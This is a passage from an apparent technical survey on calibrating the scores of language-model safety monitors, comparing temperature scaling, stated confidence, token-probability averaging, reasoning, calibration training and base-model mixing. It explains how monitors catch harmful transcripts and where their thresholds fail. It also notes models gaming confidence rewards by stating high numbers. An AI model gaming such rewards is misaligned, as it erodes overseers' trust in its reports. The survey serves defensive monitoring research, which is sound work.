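In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the model itself to try to avoid fitting a new temperature for every task. Their bilevel method gives each vocabulary token its own multiplier and offset, and solves two problems together. The inner problem trains the model's weights to predict example replies under the current multipliers and offsets. The outer problem adjusts the multipliers and offsets to make the model's predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible. The inner problem keeps the outer one from making the model uncertain about everything. An exact solution would take too much compute for a large model, so they approximate it with ordinary gradient steps.

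Four preference-tuned models were tested on multiple-choice exams, first with general instructions as the training data and then with data from the same exams.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature, other data | Bilevel, other data | Temperature, same exams | Bilevel, same exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
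| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling fitted on other data made two of the four models worse, while the bilevel method improved all four. When temperature scaling used labels from the right exams, it did better than the bilevel method on every model, usually by a wide margin. So an operator who can label even a modest number of transcripts from the monitor's own traffic has little reason to retrain the model.

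Retraining also has drawbacks that rescaling doesn't. In the first test, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama's average score on five general language benchmarks fell by almost 6 points. Results for these two models also varied noticeably between training runs. The outer problem uses no labels, but Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE, and calculating ECE requires labels.

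The method changes the weights, so the proof about AUROC doesn't apply. The ranking could improve or get worse, as it could with other weight changes, such as averaging the weights with the base model's. Jin and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so anyone who retrains a monitor this way would have to measure its AUROC again.

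## Asking the model to state a number

Temperature scaling and the other corrections start from a token probability. An operator can instead prompt the monitor to write its score as a number, such as "85". This requires only text output, so it works with Claude and other models whose providers don't return token probabilities. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether the written number is more accurate than the token probability.

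### Formats for a stated score

The simplest format is a percentage. A suspicion score, such as Martin and Roger's scale from 0 to 100, attaches a description to each range of numbers. A verbal scale replaces the numbers with phrases. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) let models choose from expressions between "Almost certain" and "Almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people on social media. The other, which needs labelled cases, used accuracy on held-out questions, so if 60% of the answers marked "Likely" were right, "Likely" counted as 0.6.

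If the provider returns token probabilities, the operator can average over all the numbers that the model might have written. On a scale from 0 to 9,

score = sum over digits of digit × P(digit) / sum over digits of P(digit)

Suppose "8" is the most likely digit for two transcripts, with a probability of 0.6 for each. For the first, the other possible digits are 9 (0.3) and 7 (0.1), so the average is 8.2. For the second, they are 2 (0.3) and 7 (0.1), so the average is 6.1. The written score is 8 for both. A single-digit scale also suits interfaces that return only the 20 most likely tokens, because 20 tokens can't cover a scale of 100 numbers.

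*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a jailbreak detector this way. The detector uses one prompt to rate how malicious a request is and another to rate how benign it is, then averages the first score with 9 minus the second. A request with a maliciousness of 7 and a benignness of 1 gets (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. The prompts also include graded example requests, so the detector isn't strictly zero-shot, but the scoring rule doesn't depend on the examples.

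### Why a written number can help when "yes" is saturated

If the evidence in a transcript makes harm 70% likely, preference tuning can push the probability of answering "yes" to "Is this harmful?" close to 1, because "yes" is the best answer. If the model is instead asked "How likely is it that this is harmful?", the best answer is "70%". Tuning might raise the probability of writing "70" from 0.3 to 0.95, but the score would still be 70.

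This argument assumes that the model can convert its evidence into a suitable number, and that its training hasn't rewarded some other number. A model learns to write confidence levels partly by imitating people, who often say "90% sure" without counting anything. The argument therefore shows only that a stated score can avoid saturation. It sometimes did in the census study by Cruz and colleagues, where a numeric prompt greatly improved Mixtral 8x22B's ranking on the employment task.

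### The original comparison

The claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in RLHF models comes from Tian and colleagues. They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table averages the expected calibration error (ECE) over the three datasets.

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | One answer with a stated probability | Four guesses, each with a probability |
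|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

The paper's main result is that stated confidence often cuts ECE by about half. Most of that reduction came from asking for several guesses. With a single answer, ECE fell by between 9% and 22% for four of the models and rose slightly for Claude 1. A monitor has only two possible verdicts, so it can't give four guesses, but it could give separate probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless". The closest format in the study, with two guesses, had an average ECE of 0.181 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.160 for GPT-4.

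The study also didn't compare stated scores with true token probabilities, because several of the models didn't return token probabilities. The first column is instead the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a proposed answer was true and estimated the probability of "True" by sampling. That method is the most similar to a monitor's yes/no question, and it had the worst average ECE, 0.315.

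The effect on ranking depended on the model and the questions. Tian and colleagues measured a model's average accuracy as they discarded more and more of its least confident answers. On TriviaQA, replacing sample agreement with a single stated probability lowered this measure from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2. On TruthfulQA, it raised the measure for every model except Claude 1, including from 0.462 to 0.622 for GPT-4. Stated scores seem to have helped most on questions that mislead models into the same wrong answer every time, where repeated sampling reveals little.

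### Overconfidence and round numbers

A month later, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion. They tested five models on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180, but its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.627, compared with 0.551 for GPT-3.5.

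One of their results shows that a stated score can look well calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering school math problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, even though every answer had the same score.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5, each with its own reasoning. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.730, against 0.652 for asking for several guesses, while the ECEs were similar (0.187 and 0.178). Nearly all of the AUROC difference came from the math problems. On the other four datasets, agreement averaged 0.681 and several guesses averaged 0.669. The two 2023 papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Asking for several guesses gives reasonable calibration,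 and sampling ranks answers better on problems where repeated attempts at reasoning produce different answers.

Newer models still give mostly high scores. *Screen Before You Interpret* (April 2026) found that the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the items in one question set and 93% in another. It classed 24 of 33 models as unusable with a threshold of 50 because their scores almost never fell below it. But some of these high scores were informative. DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model had AUROCs of 0.769, 0.765 and 0.745. These three models had either failed a test of their yes/no confidence judgments or produced too little evidence to pass it, which supports the idea that a number can carry information that a yes/no answer lacks. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so operators should repeat the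 measurement on the model they use.

Small models are worse at this. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), between 87% and 97% of stated scores were at the top of the scale, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories didn't help. Most of the models stopped answering the questions properly, and their accuracy, which had been between 59% and 76%, fell below 5%. One model kept an accuracy of 65%, so the problem may be specific to that prompt, but an operator who changes the scale should check that the verdicts haven't changed too.

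### How tied scores limit the threshold

Round numbers are a particular problem when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a monitor gives these scores to 10,000 harmless transcripts and 100 harmful ones:

| Stated score | Harmless | Harmful | False-positive rate if the threshold is here | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40 | 30 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 90 | 260 | 35 | 3.0% | 65% |
| 85 | 500 | 15 | 8.0% | 80% |
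| 80 or below | 9,200 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

An operator who can accept a false-positive rate of 1% has to set the threshold at 95, which catches 30 harmful transcripts and leaves room for 60 more false alarms. A threshold of 91 or 94 would flag the same transcripts, because the monitor never outputs a score between 90 and 95. Flagging a random 23% of the transcripts that scored 90 would use up the remaining false alarms and catch about eight more harmful cases. A finer score that ranked those transcripts could catch more. If the number of harmless transcripts scoring 95 had been 120 instead of 40, no threshold would have met the limit, and the monitor would have caught nothing.

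*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a zero-shot monitor on nine sets of prompts and replies labelled for safety. It compared a token-probability score with the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, using the same prompt for both. With reasoning switched off and a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the token score caught 30.6% of the unsafe cases on average, compared with 10.0% for the stated score. On five of the nine sets, the stated score caught none.

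The two scores had a rank correlation above 0.8, so they ordered most transcripts similarly. Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated scores. This is the most direct comparison available for a safety monitor, and it favors using the token probability when the operator can get it. But it covers only one model, and models vary widely in how many distinct numbers they use.

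Asking for a finer scale may not reduce ties between scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate pairs of replies to the same request, where people had preferred one of the two. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17% of the pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and for 20% on a scale from 1 to 99. For Llama-3.1-8B, the finer scale did reduce ties, from 35% to 24%.

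Averaging over the number tokens worked better than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across the paper's models and settings. Among the pairs that GPT-4o had tied on the nine-point scale, the averages picked the preferred reply 72% of the time. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually did better than the single written score, but no score range was reliably best across judges and datasets. An operator who has token probabilities can therefore use them with a numeric prompt as well as a yes/no one, and should compare the two prompts on labelled cases.

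### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare the stated score with different baselines. Agreement among ten samples is a much coarser score than a logit, and it is often 100% when a model repeats the same mistake. A stated score that outperforms sample agreement may still rank cases worse than the logit does.

Studies also differ in which answers they ask about. If a model always states 90% and is right on 73% of four-option questions, its ECE is 0.17 when researchers ask only about its own answers and 0.65 when they ask about every option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, which helps explain their large errors for stated percentages. A monitor's task is closer to their test, because it has to score every transcript and most are harmless. A tendency to state high numbers would therefore cause larger errors in monitoring than in tests that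 ask only about a model's own answers.

The habit of stating high numbers may not carry over to monitoring. In most of these studies, a high number means confidence in an answer, and chat models tend to write as if they are confident. A high suspicion score means the monitor suspects somebody else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence fell when the same answer came from the user instead of the model, so studies of a model's confidence in its own answers probably overstate how high a monitor's scores would be.

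Calibration also depends on the kind of uncertainty. On a quiz that a model mostly gets right, writing 95 every time adds little to its ECE. In the census study, even the best predictions were uncertain, so extreme probabilities raised ECE much more, and a numeric prompt usually improved calibration. Ambiguous transcripts are more like the census records than the quiz questions.

Finally, asking for a single stated probability affects models differently, even when they come from the same company. With Claude 1 and Claude 2, it slightly harmed the average calibration of one and improved that of the other, so a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

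### Reward models that prefer confident replies

RLHF can teach a model to overstate its confidence if the reward model gives higher rewards to replies that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. They made two copies of a reply, added "Confidence:" and a random number from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the rewards.

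ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the better replies, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the worse ones. When the worse reply had the high number and the better reply had the low one, ArmoRM scored the better reply higher only 41% of the time, down from 92% without any numbers. A DPO model used as a reward model had the same bias but much more weakly, scoring the confident copy higher for 59% of the worse replies.

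Leng and colleagues propose two changes to RLHF. The first retrains the reward model on replies with confidence levels attached, using the loss

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability of preference. The loss is low when the reward model likes high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. It uses existing preference data and needs no new labels.

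The second change leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence level from the reply, calculates the reward r for what remains, and then adjusts it:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.48 when a reply's reward is 0.6 above average and subtracts 0.48 when it is 0.6 below.

This adjustment is linear in s, so it has the same weakness as a reward for correct answers. If a reply's expected quality is even slightly above average, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating complete confidence. The adjustment pushes stated confidence in the right direction but doesn't make a calibrated number the best choice. It also treats the reward model's score as the ground truth.

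Both changes lowered ECE. For Llama 3 8B answering directly, average ECE over six datasets was 0.411 after ordinary RLHF, 0.375 with the retrained reward model and 0.334 with the adjusted reward. Average AUROC changed by only about 0.01 and stayed near 0.55, so the models' stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding the confidence terms to DPO worked better, raising Mistral 7B's average AUROC to 0.633, from 0.575 with plain DPO on the same extra data.

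The evidence that ordinary RLHF harms stated confidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Its summary says that calibration got worse, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the model before RLHF, partly because accuracy often rose. The harm was clearer when training used the original reward model and prompts that asked for a confidence level. In that setup, Llama's AUROC for direct answers fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets. Biased reward models therefore seem most harmful when training includes many stated confidence levels for them to reward.

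We also can't predict from a bias towards confident replies whether suspicion scores will be too high or too low, because a score of 2 can express as much confidence as a score of 98.

### Scores after written reasoning

Many monitors now reason in writing before they reach a verdict. Chegini and colleagues traced how this affects the token probability by interrupting the reasoning after every token and asking for the verdict. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. They found the same steady rise, on average, across cases the models wrongly flagged. By the end of the reasoning, the final token mostly repeats the conclusion already reached, so wrong verdicts look as certain as right ones.

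The usual replacement is to ask the model to state a score, but this worked no better in the test. With reasoning on and a false-positive rate of at most 1%, QwQ-32B's token score caught 16.8% of unsafe cases on average, and its stated score caught 15.5%. The stated score was better on three of the four sets of user prompts and worse on all five sets of model replies. Reasoning improved the stated score and worsened the token score, but neither score with reasoning matched the token score without it.

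Rewording the prompt recovered some of the loss. When the researchers told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, the token score after reasoning caught 40.1% of the toxic messages in one dataset, up from 21.5% at the same false-positive limit. The instruction must have changed how the messages ranked by score, because resetting the threshold would have cancelled out a mere shift in the model's own cutoff.

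Reasoning also narrows the spread of scores a model might write. Wang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the probability distribution over possible ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reasoning reduced it from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. This gives the number-token average less information to use. On RewardBench, the accuracy of using Llama's average rating to pick the better reply was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. On the benchmark's safety questions alone, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.0%. GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point overall.

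Averaging over the number tokens after a single argument doesn't capture the scores that other arguments would have led to. Suppose half of a monitor's possible arguments end in a score of 90 and half in 20. A single run gives one or the other with apparent certainty. The average over many runs is about 55, which better reflects how ambiguous the transcript is. Averaging over runs also breaks ties, since the mean of five scores that are all multiples of five can be any whole number.

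Averaging helps more when the runs differ from one another. On the math problems in the study by Xiong and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.548 for a single confidence stated after reasoning and 0.927 for agreement among five complete solutions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) kept each answer fixed and resampled only the model's analysis of how sure it was. Averaging those confidence levels improved the Brier score only modestly, because the analyses mostly agreed. A monitor should therefore repeat the whole judgment, not just the final estimate.

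Averaging scores from runs with and without reasoning can also work better than using either score alone. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B's token scores when spotting answers unsupported by a source document. On questions about Covid-19, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the score without reasoning caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers, the score with reasoning caught 70.6%, and the average caught 79.2%. Averaging needs only one more output token than the run with reasoning alone.

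### Training a model to state honest numbers

Developers can also reward accurate numbers directly. Damani and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

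p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier term here. With log loss, the expected reward at q = p would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.19 for p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

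The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on these questions and on six other datasets.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, training task | AUROC, training task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
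| Stated, after a reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability of the answer, same model | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after the combined reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task without a significant loss of accuracy. On other tasks the error was still 0.21, which is too large for an operator to treat the numbers as probabilities. The token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness were poorly calibrated but ranked answers slightly better on the training task, while the combined reward ranked them better on new tasks. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

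The reward could be simpler for a monitor. The correct label for a transcript the monitor didn't write doesn't depend on the monitor's output, so the monitor can't improve its score by choosing an easy answer, and the negative Brier score would be enough as the reward. The training needs labelled transcripts, and an operator with only a few hundred would probably do better to fit a correction such as Platt scaling to the existing scores.

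Later work found that this kind of training can stall. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three recent reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what a model tries. For a number that the model writes with probability π, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that number's logit is

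π × (expected reward for that number − average expected reward)

If the model writes "0.3" once in a thousand attempts, the slope can't exceed 0.001, even when 0.3 is the right answer. The model can still lower its ECE by switching between a few high numbers, which doesn't help it separate right answers from wrong ones. After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

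The paper's remedy is a round of supervised tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the share that were correct and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then train on the same number of responses for each target value, so the model practices writing low numbers as well as high ones. The tuning improved calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

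Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, report a different problem with combined rewards. As a model's answers improve, it can get most of the reward by always stating high confidence. The theorem about the best possible model doesn't rule this out, because training may stop far from the optimum. So they train confidence separately, using DPO on pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence levels. When they later train for factual accuracy, they exclude the confidence tokens from the update.

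The result was mixed. On one benchmark of long factual answers, AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model to 0.667. On short biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly.

Supervised training can also use a scoring rule, without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) defines a loss over a fixed set of confidence tokens. The loss is lowest when the model writes the token closest to the true probability, so a chance of 0.667 should produce "67%". Because the loss covers the whole set of tokens, it can correct numbers that the model rarely writes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal states before and after calibration training and concluded that they already contained information about likely errors before training. Training mainly improved how the model put that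 information into words, and its stated confidence in most wrong answers fell from high to low. If the same is true of harm, a tuned monitor that writes 95 for everything may still have a usable score in its internal states.

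## Base models and tuned models with calibration restored

Besides correcting a model's scores, an operator with access to its weights can run the base model instead of the tuned one, mix the two, or train the tuned model further to make its token probabilities more accurate.

### Prompting a base model to monitor

A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so the operator has to write a document whose next word is the verdict. The document could start with the policy, then show a few past transcripts, each followed by a line such as "Violates the policy: no", and end with the new transcript and the words "Violates the policy:". The score is again the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

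Researchers developed prompts like this for chat. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing three example exchanges, and the base Mistral-7B then got slightly better ratings than Mistral's tuned version (4.63 versus 4.44). *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that only two of the base models it tested, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, matched their tuned versions on the first reply, and that base models did much worse on the second.

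A monitor writes only one word, so it needs fewer of the skills that these tests measured. But it still has to apply a policy, and a few examples may not teach that. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, added 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt of a tuned GPT-4o model that was looking for harassment and violence. The examples didn't help, and adding more tended to make the ranking worse, perhaps because the passages were hundreds of tokens long. Agent transcripts are often much longer. A base model has more to learn from examples than a tuned one, so this result may not hold for base models.

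The examples can also shift the scores. If half of them end in "yes", a model that predicts documents may move its probability of "yes" toward 50%, which makes its scores too high for ordinary traffic.

### What a base model gains and loses

Base models are much better calibrated than tuned models on exam questions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier compared base and tuned versions of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, and the tuned models had ECEs between 0.33 and 0.66. Accuracy differed by three points or less between the base and tuned versions. The MMLU-Pro prompts included five worked examples, but the base models didn't need them to be well calibrated. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions and was run without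 examples, the base Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.597 for the tuned version.

The loss shows up in IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions such as "write at least 400 words":

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 19% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 73% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for a monitor, because writing 400 words and applying a policy are different skills. But the more direct evidence also favors tuned models. Azmat and colleagues found that base models were worse than their tuned versions at ranking harmful replies, even with four labelled examples. In the census study by Cruz and colleagues, base models gave most people scores near 0.5.

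### Letting the base model score the tuned model's answers

A compromise is to take the verdict from the tuned model and the confidence from the base model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, feed the tuned model's answer to the base model and average the probabilities that the base model gives to its tokens:

confidence = (1/T) × sum of P_base(token t given the prompt and earlier tokens)

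Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. Running a second model roughly doubles the cost, so they also trained a cheaper substitute, a single matrix that converts the tuned model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns this estimate into probabilities. Neither version needs labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECEs were:

| Questions | Tuned model's own probability | Scored by base model | Matrix | Temperature fitted on labels |
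|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The base model's scores were much better calibrated than the tuned model's, but they were still poorly calibrated on two of the four datasets. Across three models and five datasets, temperature scaling with labels had a lower ECE than scoring with the base model in 12 of 15 comparisons. Scoring with the base model is therefore mainly useful to operators without labels.

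When a monitor gives a one-word verdict, the confidence is the base model's probability of that word. The operator still depends on how well the base model applies the policy. *SupportCal* (2026) relies on the base model less directly. Like the method of Luo and colleagues, it uses the base model only to fit one temperature for the tuned model. It differs from their method in using pretrained models to decide how much weight each unlabelled case gets.

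All of this requires a base model, and developers seldom offer strong ones publicly. Xiao and colleagues designed their repair method for operators who have only the tuned model, a situation they describe as common. Many open-weight families do have base versions, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained them for all 12 tuned models in its main experiments. But an open-weight release doesn't necessarily include the base weights, so an operator who plans to use them should check before choosing a model.

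### Sensitivity to paraphrase

Tuning may also make a model's answers depend more on the wording of a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and used how much the answers varied in meaning to predict whether the model was right. They call the result calibration, but their measure, AUROC, assesses ranking.

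| Questions and wordings | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, which suggests that a single wording already reflected its uncertainty reasonably well. Paraphrasing raised the chat model's AUROC by four to five points, but it remained below the base model's.

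Cox and colleagues also calculated what share of the variation came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, a model that ignored wording would have a share of about 17%. The base model's share was 34% on TriviaQA and 26% on Natural Questions, and the chat model's was 38% and 32%. With six wordings, the two models' shares were nearly equal. The chat model's higher shares with two wordings may not mean that it is more sensitive to wording. If tuning makes repeated answers to the same wording more alike, the share due to wording rises even if the effect of wording doesn't.

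The evidence comes from one pair of small models from 2023. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but Llama 2 Chat was also instruction-tuned. Still, the remedy takes little compute and doesn't require a base model. For GPT-3.5, spreading 12 answers over four wordings instead of one raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.835 to 0.874. An operator could similarly average a monitor's log-odds over several wordings of its prompt.

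### Mixing the weights of the two models

An operator who has both models can blend them. The simplest way is to average each weight in the base model with the same weight in the tuned model:

new weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

At λ = 0 this gives the base model and at λ = 1 the tuned one. For their main results, Hu and colleagues used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

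new weights = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) × base weights + sin(λΩ) × tuned weights] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. When the angle is small, the two formulas give almost the same model. For Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5, both produced models with about 44% accuracy on MMLU-Pro and an ECE of about 0.27. The mixing requires no training and can run on an ordinary processor.

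Mixing two models' weights is different from averaging their probabilities, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A mixture could work badly even when both models work well. Hu and colleagues suggest that mixing works here because tuning moves the weights only a short way, through a region where intermediate models also perform well. They don't have a formal theory of why some mixtures are more accurate than both models.

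For Gemma-3-12B, the path from base to tuned looks like this:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77% |

The mixture is most accurate at intermediate values of λ, where it beats both models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises steadily with λ, and at the most accurate mixture it is nine times the base model's.

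The results for equal mixtures of other models were similar:

| Model | Base: accuracy, ECE | λ = 0.5: accuracy, ECE | Tuned: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 0.037 | 51.9%, 0.219 | 47.8%, 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1%, 0.044 | 36.4%, 0.122 | 32.8%, 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 0.063 | 45.5%, 0.148 | 43.1%, 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7%, 0.059 | 36.5%, 0.049 | 37.7%, 0.191 |

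Llama-3.1-8B came closest to combining the strengths of the base and tuned models. With a third mixing method and λ = 0.8, the mixed model had an accuracy of 37.9% and an ECE of 0.057, both marginally better than either original model's. But it followed only 35% of the IFEval instructions, compared with 73% for the tuned model.

For a monitor, the main objection to mixing is that it weakens instruction following. An equal mixture of the base and tuned Gemma-3-12B models follows fewer than half of the IFEval instructions. At λ = 0.9 the mixture follows almost as many as the tuned model, but its ECE is only a fifth lower. Hu and colleagues note that temperature scaling needs labels and, unlike mixing, can't improve accuracy. But an operator who has labels can usually get a much lower ECE from temperature scaling, without weakening the model's ability to follow a policy. The operator could also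 mix first and then fit a temperature.

One of Hu and colleagues' safety tests may be direct evidence about monitoring. On ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements, the tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86%, the mixture at λ = 0.9 scored 58%, and every mixture up to λ = 0.5 scored 43%, the same as the base model. Hu and colleagues interpret these scores as a measure of how toxic a model's own output is, but the evaluation software they used normally runs ToxiGen as a yes/no question about whether a statement is hateful. If they ran it that way, mixing in just 10% of the base model's weights lowered accuracy on a simple monitoring task by 28 percentage points. The identical scores of 43% would fit a model that gives nearly every statement the same answer. Such a model might still rank the statements well, in which case a new threshold would fix its verdicts. The paper doesn't report AUROC,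 which measures this ranking, so it would be worth measuring for any monitor that uses mixed weights.

Losing safety training matters less for a monitor than for a chatbot, because a monitor that outputs only a score does not need to refuse requests.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

To restore calibration, Xiao and colleagues train the preference-tuned model a little more. They attribute its poor calibration to preference collapse, in which tuning exaggerates people's preferences. On multiple-choice questions, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

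Their theory describes when training can fix this without reducing accuracy. They define a target model, the most accurate one possible with an ECE of zero. Suppose its accuracy is 60%. A model with 50% accuracy is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it can reach an ECE of zero and stay as accurate. A model with 70% accuracy is in the non-calibratable regime. It has to become less accurate to reach an ECE of zero, because no model with an ECE of zero can be more than 60% accurate.

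The second half of this argument is true by definition. The theory also doesn't locate the threshold for a real model, a problem Xiao and colleagues leave open. If models could represent any set of probabilities, a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 1 would have perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero, and every other model would be calibratable. The threshold therefore makes sense only relative to what an architecture and a training method can achieve.

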